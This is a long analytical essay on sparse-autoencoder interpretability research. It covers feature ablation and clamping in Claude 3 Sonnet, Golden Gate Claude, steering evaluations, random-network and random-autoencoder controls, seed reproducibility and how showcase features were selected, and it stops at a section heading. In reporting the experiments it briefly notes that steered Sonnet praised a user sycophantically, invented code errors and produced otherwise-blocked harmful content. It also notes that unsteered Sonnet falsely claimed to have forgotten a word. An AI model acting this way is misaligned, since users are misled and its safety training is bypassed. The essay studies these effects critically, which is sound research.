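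How active a feature was poorly predicted its effect on the model's output. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effects. Across two prompts that the team analysed comprehensively, activation and ablation effect had a correlation of 0.12. These figures compare different features, so they don't contradict the claim that a given feature has more effect when it fires more strongly. But a list of the most active features can be a misleading account of why the model gave an answer.

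### Clamping a feature

Templeton's team is better known for steering, in which they clamped a feature to a chosen value while Sonnet was running. They had to allow for the autoencoder's errors. Its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$, which leaves a sizable remainder. If they had simply replaced the activations with a modified reconstruction, they would have removed this remainder too, and any odd behavior might have come from the loss. They therefore changed the feature's activation from $f_i$ to the chosen value $c$ within the reconstruction and added the original error back:

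$$\mathbf{x}'=\big[\hat{\mathbf{x}}+(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i\big]+(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})=\mathbf{x}+(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so if $c$ equals the feature's natural activation, the model runs exactly as usual. Any change in the output is therefore due to the clamping. The researchers clamped the feature at every token, including those of the user's question.

They express $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. A negative value, which never occurs naturally, subtracts the feature's direction. Some of their examples are:

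| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | It identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Asked the best way to a grocery store down the street, it answers "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk" |
| Code error | 3× | It invents an error message for a correct Python program |
| Code error | −5× | It ignores a bug and gives the output that working code would have produced |
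| Addition | 5× | It says that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explains that the function adds |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | It lavishly praises a user who claims to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| AI assistant | −2× | Asked who it is, it replies that it is a person |

Steering with some other features made Sonnet produce harmful content that its training normally prevents.

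The code-error feature could be steered in both directions. When the prompt also indicated that a new line of code was beginning, clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet rewrite the function without the bug, although Templeton and colleagues note that this depended on details of the prompt. Clamping it in the positive direction made Sonnet invent an error message for adding one whole number to another, an operation Python supports.

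Steering typically produced interesting results only when a feature was set to values beyond any seen in the training data. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in normal text several related features would be active together. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum in that data. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

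### Golden Gate Claude

On May 23, 2024, two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Users could reach the model by clicking a bridge logo on Anthropic's website, and it stayed online for 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the post announcing the demonstration, describes typical replies. If asked how to spend \$10, the model would suggest paying the toll to drive across the bridge. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, posted a recipe from the model that ends with pouring warm chocolate over the bridge and letting it dry, with the bridge still open to pedestrians. A notice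 told users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

Anthropic wanted people to see the effect of its interpretability work. It wrote that its ability to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand how large language models really work". It stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further on text about bridges, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

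Unlike the paper, the Golden Gate Claude demonstration let anyone try their own prompts, so the effect couldn't depend on a few that Anthropic had picked. Otherwise it added little as an experiment. It involved a single feature, and Anthropic's post doesn't say how strongly that feature was clamped, how often the bridge came up, or how much the replies got worse.

The change to the activations can fairly be called "precise" because it was along one direction, but its effect on behavior was not precise, as most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The contrast with role-playing is also accurate, since Anthropic changed the model's activations rather than instructing it to play a part. But instructions to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity could have produced similar conversations, so the demonstration is evidence about features only because the method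 is known.

### From an output to a meaning

Steering can't show that a feature fires *only* on its supposed concept. In the clamping equation, when a feature is not naturally active, $f_i$ is zero and clamping adds $c$ times the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the model's activations. This doesn't depend on the encoder, which determines when the feature fires. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature had also fired on every mention of opera but kept the same direction, the steered model would have written exactly the same text on prompts that mention neither bridges nor opera.

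Steering might still reveal a second meaning in a feature's direction. If the direction pointed equally towards bridges and opera, the steered model should mention both. But clamping a feature to a high value makes an unequal mixture hard to see. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the scores of bridge words per unit of activation and 0.8 to those of opera words, and its highest natural activation is 5. At an activation of 2, it raises the odds of a bridge word relative to an opera word by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so the feature clearly promotes both. At 10 times the maximum, or 50, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a reader would see only bridges in the output. The scores in a large model won't keep rising proportionally, but the example shows why a dramatic effect is not necessarily a clearer test of a feature's meaning than a small one.

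Steering a feature at 10 times its maximum also gives little evidence of what it does at natural strengths, since Sonnet's later layers can respond quite differently to such a large value. The ablations for the Kobe Bryant question and in the one-layer model avoid this problem.

Features with different meanings can also have the same effect. In one experiment by Templeton and colleagues, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, although a model of this type can't delete what is in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the researchers clamped that feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Someone who saw only the outputs could reasonably have labelled both features "honesty".

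### Labels from inputs that predicted outputs

Templeton and colleagues answer some of this well. They wrote their labels using only text on which the features fired, then intervened on prompts where the features were inactive. The labels still predicted what would happen, which the team calls "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features.

This argument is strong because a dictionary with millions of features could in principle promote almost any topic when one of them is turned up. If a feature's firing and its effect were unrelated, a feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge would be very unlikely to make the model talk about that bridge. Steering is also stronger evidence than the 2023 automated test of logit weights, in which Claude saw some of the tokens that each feature promotes before it wrote the label. The successful examples therefore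 show that, for some features, what activates the feature is closely related in meaning to what it makes the model write.

The prediction is quite loose, however. The researchers varied the steering strength for each feature and judged by eye whether the output fitted the feature's label. A person who can choose the strength and the prompt has many chances to find an output that fits. The paper gives no success rate for a fixed procedure applied to randomly chosen features, so the examples don't show how often a label based on the inputs that activate a feature predicts the output when that feature is steered.

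The argument also doesn't establish that the feature has only one meaning. A label that describes a feature's strongest activations may well predict the main effect of steering but leave out the other things the feature fires on. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature makes Sonnet mention a bridge, but this doesn't help explain why the feature fires weakly on screw holes.

### Steering without an autoencoder

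Researchers were steering language models before sparse autoencoders became popular, usually by adding a direction computed from examples. A simple version takes the model's average activation on texts with some property, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. The resulting direction doesn't have to be monosemantic to work. If such directions steer as well as features do, steering alone is weak evidence that features are monosemantic.

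Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind in an appendix. They took seven cases in which they had steered successfully with a feature found using one or two example texts. For each case, they computed a difference direction from positive examples like these and negative ones, and tuned its strength by hand. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the difference direction worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, among them secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature steered the model usefully. They couldn't interpret any of the difference directions from the texts that most strongly activated them.

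Five out of seven sounds decisive, but the features had succeeded in all seven cases before the comparison began. Cases in which a difference direction worked and a feature failed could not have entered the sample. One or two examples are also very few for this method. Two texts differ in many ways besides the intended concept, and their difference includes all of them. Suppose that the concept contributes a component of length 1 to the difference, and that the accidental differences between each pair of texts contribute one of length 3 in a random direction. After averaging over $k$ pairs, the cosine similarity with the concept's true direction is about

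$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/k}}$$

This is 0.32 with one pair and 0.96 with 100 pairs, so a method that fails with one or two examples may do well with a hundred.

Templeton's team makes much the same concession, saying that other methods may match or outperform features when given more examples. They expect features to be useful mainly for suggesting directions nobody would have thought to look for, which is a sensible reason to use an autoencoder. The comparison also suggests that a feature's direction can be cleaner than one computed from the few texts used to find the feature, which is modest evidence for features.

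With plenty of labelled data, difference directions and similar methods can be useful. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, used part of BBQ, a benchmark for bias in question answering, to compute eight steering vectors, each for one kind of social bias, such as age, gender or race. After individual tuning, the vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third, so some of the success was specific to the benchmark used for tuning. The method used no dictionary of features, and its success gives no reason to think that a model has eight monosemantic units for bias.

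In 2025, a broader comparison on open models ranked sparse autoencoder features among the least effective ways of steering a model towards a given concept. This result doesn't refute monosemanticity, because a feature might have a single meaning and still steer the model poorly, particularly if the model normally expresses the concept through several features at once.

### Steering 29 features and measuring the results

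In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a more systematic study of steering in Claude 3 Sonnet. It covers 29 features related to social bias and political views, each tested at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The team measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They measured bias with BBQ and a set of questions about abortion and immigration. They sampled ten answers to each question.

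Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on general ability. Beyond that range, accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and the limits were similar for all 29 features. The team used the May paper's method, so the strengths appear to be multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If so, the 10× clamping that made Sonnet identify as the Golden Gate Bridge was outside the range in which steering these other features had little effect on the model's abilities.

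*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes an example of what can happen at high steering strengths. Durmus and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model used both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. This output still fits the label, arguably better than before, but it no longer answers the prompt.

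Within the usable range, many effects matched the features' labels. Anthropic found that raising the "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. When the researchers raised a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5, the share of anti-abortion answers rose by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47 points.

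Other effects were harder to predict. Over the same range, the "gender bias awareness" feature increased the gender bias score by 10%, though one might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers raised it by only 3.9 points.

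On the face of it, these off-target effects count against monosemanticity, since the anti-abortion feature seems to act on two separate topics. But the appendix contains a comparison that weakens this conclusion. Durmus and colleagues also tried ordinary instructions, telling the model to support or oppose abortion, and measured its answers on both topics. The differences, in percentage points, were:

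| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature raised from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Instruction changed from "generally support" abortion rights to "generally oppose" abortion | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Instruction changed from "strongly support" to "strongly against" | +55.0 | +7.6 |

Moderate instructions about abortion changed the answers about immigration even more than steering the feature did, while strong instructions had a much smaller effect. The instructions mention only abortion, so their effect on the immigration answers presumably comes from what Sonnet has learned about which political opinions go together. The feature's effect on those answers might have the same origin. If so, the feature could represent only opposition to abortion, and later parts of the model would connect it to immigration.

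The study can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the feature is mixed. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine what happens between the feature and the answer. For example, if the feature's direction had a component that directly promoted opposition to immigration, removing that component should eliminate the spillover and leave the effect on abortion answers largely intact. Chanin and colleagues used this kind of test on the "short" feature.

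### Detecting a concept and producing it

Anthropic had chosen the study's features by the contexts in which they fire, and it saw "no inherent reason" why those contexts should correspond directly to a feature's effect on the output. This was more cautious than its position in the May paper, where it took the match between contexts and effects as compelling evidence for the labels.

The difference between detecting a concept and producing it was already visible in the one-layer model. The feature that responds to "the" in abstract algebra promotes words like "subgroup", which are likely to come next. A researcher would label this feature "the" from its inputs alone, but "algebraic nouns" from its outputs alone. If somebody pinned it while the model wrote a recipe, a reader relying on the input label would expect a run of definite articles and would probably see the actual output as a failure.

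In the deeper model, the text a feature fires on can differ more from the feature's effect on the model. The California feature in the Kobe Bryant example fires most strongly on text *after* a mention of California, not on the name itself. A feature might also respond to a concept because the model needs to avoid it. Anthropic warns that its automatic labels give the topic of the text a feature fires on but don't necessarily show which way the feature pushes the model on that topic. This could explain why a feature labelled "awareness" of bias increased bias.

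Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another, because the tests measure different properties of a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition under which part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions: it is active when the concept appears in the input, and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Golden Gate Claude is strong evidence that its feature meets the second condition. Evidence on the first has to come from tests of when the feature fires.

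Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with published autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model. They extracted features and steered with them, so the basic effect is not unique to Claude. But steering was fragile, and its effects depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. Since they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, their results bear on Anthropic's features only if different models learn broadly similar ones, which they explicitly assume.

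They point out that steering was supposed to be both a practical way to control models and a way to confirm labels that another language model had written automatically. Fragility is a nuisance for control but a deeper problem for confirming labels. If a feature produces the expected topic at one strength and something else at another, a researcher needs a reason to treat the first result as the feature's true meaning. Choosing the strength at which the output matches the label would make the test circular.

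Damage to the model's general performance raises the same problem, and later studies still found such damage. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially degraded performance even when it controlled the target behavior. *Mind the coherence gap*, an Alignment Forum post about a small study of Llama models, likewise found that steering with features changed behavior more than prompting did but clearly reduced coherence. In the largest model tested, letting a language model help choose the features gave better results for both behavior and coherence than a fully automatic method.

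## Would the same tests have passed features from a network that had learned nothing?

When a feature fires depends on the text as well as the model. Text has structure before a model processes it: most words are rare, the same words recur, and Arabic letters usually appear next to other Arabic letters. A sparse code for almost any function of text might therefore look meaningful. Researchers can repeat the tests on a network with random weights to find out how much of this apparent meaning comes from what the model has learned.

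Heap and colleagues give a simple argument that random weights would preserve much of this structure. Suppose that each input $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum of a few concept directions out of a large set, plus some noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. The directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and a sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ gives the strength of each concept. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

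$$W\mathbf{x}=W(D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon})=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the list $\mathbf{z}$ hasn't changed. An autoencoder that could recover the concepts from $\mathbf{x}$ may therefore be able to recover them from $W\mathbf{x}$, even if $W$ is random. Real networks aren't linear, and random ones may also add sparse structure. In toy experiments, small random networks turned even unstructured noise into outputs that were fairly easy to encode sparsely. Heap's team doesn't determine which effect matters more.

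### Shuffling the weights of the one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Many of the new autoencoder's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does alone.

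That seems right, but "Towards Monosemanticity" judged the shuffled model by inspection and didn't put its features through the blinded rating. Some would probably have done well. A feature that fires on every "span" and on nothing else could earn full marks for confidence (3), activating tokens (5) and specificity (3), for a total of 11 out of 14 even if the next tokens it promotes are nonsense. That is above the threshold of 8 and just below the trained features' median of 12. The shuffled model also had many features that nobody could interpret, so the rating might still have separated the two models, depending on how common each kind of feature was.

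Heap's team says the 2023 paper showed that automated scores distinguished random one-layer models from trained ones, but the paper's discussion of the shuffled model mentions only inspection.

### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

In 2025, Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger models and with automated scoring. They used the Pythia family of open models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

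| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All the weights, as they stood before training |
| Re-randomized | All the weights, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | All the weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into scores for tokens |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs; the other weights are the trained ones |

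Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then read text with some tokens marked and used only the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

For the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control. The noise control shows that the test doesn't pass everything. But a network can apparently do well without having learned anything, as long as it gives each token a consistent vector.

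Random networks did worse than trained ones on these tests when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The 2023 inspection of a one-layer model may therefore have been a poor guide to larger ones. Dictionary size may partly explain the narrowing gap. Heap's autoencoders had 64 features for each activation in the model, so larger models had larger dictionaries. A dictionary with more features than there are tokens in the vocabulary could give every token its own feature.

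### Similar averages, simpler features

Heap's team claims only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. When they looked at individual features, they saw a clear difference between the two kinds of model.

In one random network, a feature fires on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in "Christian leaders", at almost exactly the same strength. Another fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A third fires on "papers", whether they are abrasive papers, a student's essays or vehicle documents. Each is easy to describe as a response to one word, but none distinguishes between the word's meanings. By contrast, a feature in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on parts of many different surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and it scored 0.90.

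To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Measured in bits, a feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

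Entropy alone can't identify abstract features, because a feature that fires on a jumble of unrelated tokens also has a high value. The noise control had consistently high entropy, in fact. The more informative result combines the two measures. In random networks, features that responded to a wider variety of tokens were generally harder to explain. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain. These are the best candidates for learned concepts, and an average score hides them among features that respond to a single word. (Heap's team calculated the entropy from the examples that activate each feature most strongly, so it describes only the top of the activation spectrum.)

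The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. As Heap's team notes, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Words are sparse and already carry meaning, so a random network that just passes them along will have features that look meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once does not appear as a single symbol in the record of the game.

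### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Another control keeps the trained language model but makes part of the autoencoder random, to test whether the features' good scores depend on what the autoencoder learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. The first fixes every feature's direction at a random value. The second lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values, so training can adjust only the threshold at which each feature fires and the direction it adds.

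For one common type of autoencoder with about 74,000 features, the average results in a middle layer of Gemma were:

| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the same study, GPT-4o mini described 200 randomly chosen features of each version and used the descriptions to predict which passages activate them. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with directions near random, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

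Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and that the restricted versions match fully trained ones. The evidence for the match is weaker. Across the models, layers and restrictions they tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing facts. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no significance test.

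The scores also look closer than they are because their baselines aren't zero. Guessing scores 0.5 at identifying a concept. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact (such as that Paris is in France) and how often it leaves other facts alone (such as that Parisians speak French), so an edit that did nothing would presumably also score about 0.5. On editing facts, full training scores 0.22 above that baseline, and random directions score only 0.05 above it.

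The version with directions near random performs about as well as full training on interpretability and editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far more than chance would produce. The encoder is also fully trained, so training determines when the features fire.

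The version with the random encoder is the most relevant to monosemanticity, because monosemanticity is mainly about when a feature fires. On the interpretability test, only about 30% of this version's features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained features averaged 0.90. Still, the best-scoring features from the restricted versions include ones for future events and deadlines, for measurements, and for words about kindness. Anyone who saw only these examples would have little reason to suspect that part of the autoencoder was random.

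Korznikov's team also tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They built each artificial activation by adding a few of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, using some directions much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. None was the ReLU type that Anthropic used in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to Anthropic's autoencoders. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

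### Do the same features appear again?

Korznikov and colleagues noticed that one of their autoencoders reached most of its final accuracy within the first 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If the finished features depend on those starting points, retraining from a different random start should produce different features.

Bricken and colleagues had made a related check in 2023, using two one-layer models that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the starting weights). For each feature in the first model's dictionary, they found the feature in the second's whose activations correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. Their four showcase features had close matches, with correlations of 0.91 for Arabic, 0.92 for DNA, 0.85 for base64 and 0.92 for Hebrew. The median across the dictionary was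 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Features from the two models that fired together also tended to help predict the same tokens, though their logit weights sometimes differed greatly. Two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their logit weights. Both strongly promote the period that comes next, and the rest of their weights look like interference. The two models' features matched much better when Bricken's team multiplied each feature's activation by its weight for the token that actually followed.

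These matches are good evidence that many features are not accidents of one training run. They don't show whether the features come from the model or the text, because both models learned from the same text. Even two random networks could easily both have a feature for "papers". Bricken and colleagues also point to similar findings in other models, such as another researcher's German detector and a base64 neuron from their own earlier work. But much of the text that language models learn from is similar too.

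Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a feature has a meaning. In the replication published alongside the 2023 paper, Nanda found that more than half of his autoencoder's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. The direction appeared again with new seeds, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the model, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

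A stricter check trains autoencoders on the same language model's activations and changes only the autoencoder's seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with three language models. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

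The 30% figure probably shouldn't be applied directly to the Anthropic dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind Anthropic used, were more stable than the newer TopK kind, even at the same sparsity. Bricken's median correlation of 0.72 also doesn't measure the share of features that match. Neither figure gives the share of Claude 3 Sonnet's features that would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained with a new seed.

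Features that don't reappear when an autoencoder is retrained may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would have a close match in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording or spelling. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of the activation space in every run, even though each run divided that region differently.

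Suppose that two concepts have directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ at right angles. One autoencoder learns these directions, and another learns $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$. No feature in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the second, although both pairs span the same plane. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the model's concepts, each feature in the second autoencoder mixes the two.

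Two runs can disagree even if every feature in both has a single clear meaning. For example, one run might divide the uses of "the" by subject and another by the kind of noun that follows. Low agreement is therefore a serious problem for the claim that a dictionary contains the model's own units, but much weaker evidence against the claim that its features are monosemantic.

### Tests that a single-word feature would pass

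A feature that fires on every "papers" would have passed several of the earlier tests, and a random network can supply plenty of such features. It would do very well on the 2023 explain-and-predict test. A third of the test passages contained the tokens that activate a feature most strongly, placed out of context, but these don't lower the score of a feature that fires regardless of context. It should also do well on the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, because GPT-4.1-mini would be shown examples with "papers" marked in every one and would use the word in its new passages. High scores on these tests still show that a feature is easy to describe and fires reliably, but they are poor evidence that it represents something the model learned.

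The results from random networks also strengthen the earlier worry that features score better than neurons partly because they are sparse, not because of anything the model learned.

The Arabic test is harder to classify. There is no particular reason for different Arabic tokens to share a direction in a network with shuffled weights, so a feature covering most of the script would be surprising. But even a random network mixes some information from earlier tokens into later ones, which could produce a feature for Arabic passages. In their discussion of the shuffled model, Bricken and colleagues don't mention whether it had such a feature.

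Other tests would have shown whether a feature responded only to a single word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on descriptions of the bridge in six languages that share almost no tokens. The code-error feature fired on "rihgt" in a program but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A network can have features like these only if it relates different words or treats the same word differently depending on context. Random weights might do a little of this by accident, but they are very unlikely to do it in a way that matches the features' labels.

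Features from a random network would be least likely to pass tests of what a feature does to the output, because such a network has no sensible predictions for a feature to change. Removing the Kobe Bryant and California features lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" only because the model had learned to connect them. The results for random directions in Gemma don't undermine this, since that test used combinations of features chosen to edit a fact and did not check whether one labelled feature had the effect its label implies. But the ablations don't show that these features are the only way to divide up what Sonnet learned. An autoencoder trained from another seed might have divided it differently and produced an equally convincing list of features.

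## How were the displayed features chosen, and how did that shape impressions?

Anthropic's two papers present most of their features with a short name and a few lines of highlighted text. Someone had to choose each feature and its texts, and steering examples also required choosing a prompt and a steering strength. Any of these choices can make features look more monosemantic than they usually are.

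Both teams disclosed that they had selected the features they displayed. Bricken and colleagues call their four case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues say that their first four features, which they picked for their straightforward interpretations, aren't representative.

### Searching the dictionary

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were too big to read through, so Templeton's team searched them. They usually wrote a prompt about a concept, looked up the features most active on one of the prompt's tokens, and read the automatic labels. The feature most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was the one that later became famous. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

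The most active features often related to punctuation, syntax or single words. In those cases, the researchers kept only features that were active on all of several prompts, and frequently removed any that were also active on contrasting prompts. To find a feature for insecure code, they trained a classifier on examples of safe and vulnerable programs. They also looked for features whose directions were close to that of an interesting feature, and for features with a large estimated effect on the output.

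These are sensible ways to find a feature for a particular purpose, but they hide many ordinary features from the reader. In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and listed the most active features, leaving out those that were also active on a question about the weather. Of the 12 features listed, four concern robots or AI, including one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Others concern ghosts and entrapment, and a few are more ordinary, such as quotation marks and negation. Because the filter removes whatever Sonnet uses to handle any question, someone who sees only the list could easily think that Sonnet's activity was mostly about robots and ghosts. Templeton and colleagues also urge caution in interpreting the result, but mainly because nobody knows how the model uses these features.

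The 2023 case studies also leave out ordinary features. They cover Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew, each of which is a whole kind of text. But Bricken and colleagues report that one of the most common types of feature is much narrower, responding to one token in one kind of context, like the many features for "the". They hadn't expected so many of these. A reader who knew only the four case studies would have a poor idea of what a typical feature is like, even if the typical feature were just as monosemantic.

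All four case-study features were also well above the dictionary's median in how closely they matched features in a second model, so anyone who generalized from them would overestimate how reproducible features are. The base64 feature, for example, turned up so reliably that the team used its presence to check whether a training run had worked. Nobody has equivalent figures for how monosemantic features are, because the programs that checked these four can't check most others.

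### How many good features does a gallery need?

The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 11.7 million features, excluding the 65% that are dead. If only 1% of these were monosemantic, there would still be about 117,000 to display. Templeton and colleagues list about 90 safety-related features in an appendix, in addition to the dozens in the main text. Ten times as many examples would still be less than 1% of those 117,000 features.

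Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that 90% of live features are monosemantic, $H_2$ the hypothesis that 1% are, and $E$ the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose that $E$ is a gallery of 100 good features, chosen by people who could search the whole dictionary. They would almost certainly find 100 under either hypothesis, so the middle fraction is about 1 and the gallery hardly changes the odds. If $E$ is instead three features drawn at random, all of them monosemantic, the fraction is 0.9³/0.01³, or 729,000, so they are much stronger evidence than the gallery.

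The displayed features are better evidence that features generally have only one meaning if the searchers couldn't choose freely. Finding a clean feature for each of 100 concepts named in advance would be hard to explain if only 1% of features were clean. How often searches failed therefore matters, but Templeton and colleagues don't report this for most of the displayed features. They report it for some categories, such as the London boroughs, but there a feature only needed an explanation that singled out the concept, which is a much lower standard than having only one meaning.

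One of the four opening examples, the transit infrastructure feature, may have taken less searching to find than the others. It is number 3 in a dictionary of about a million features. If the numbering is arbitrary, a search by concept would land on one of the first four features (0 to 3) only about four times in a million, so it seems more likely that someone opened the first few features and looked. If only 1% of features were that easy to interpret, the chance of finding one among the first four would be about 4%. This is a guess about how the team found the feature, and one feature is a small sample, but it suggests that such features are fairly common.

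None of this counts against the weaker claim that some features are monosemantic. In early 2024 it was unclear whether the method would work at all on a large commercial model, and a few good features were enough to show that it could. The evidence about the typical feature comes from separate tests that both teams ran on random features.

### Twenty strongest texts

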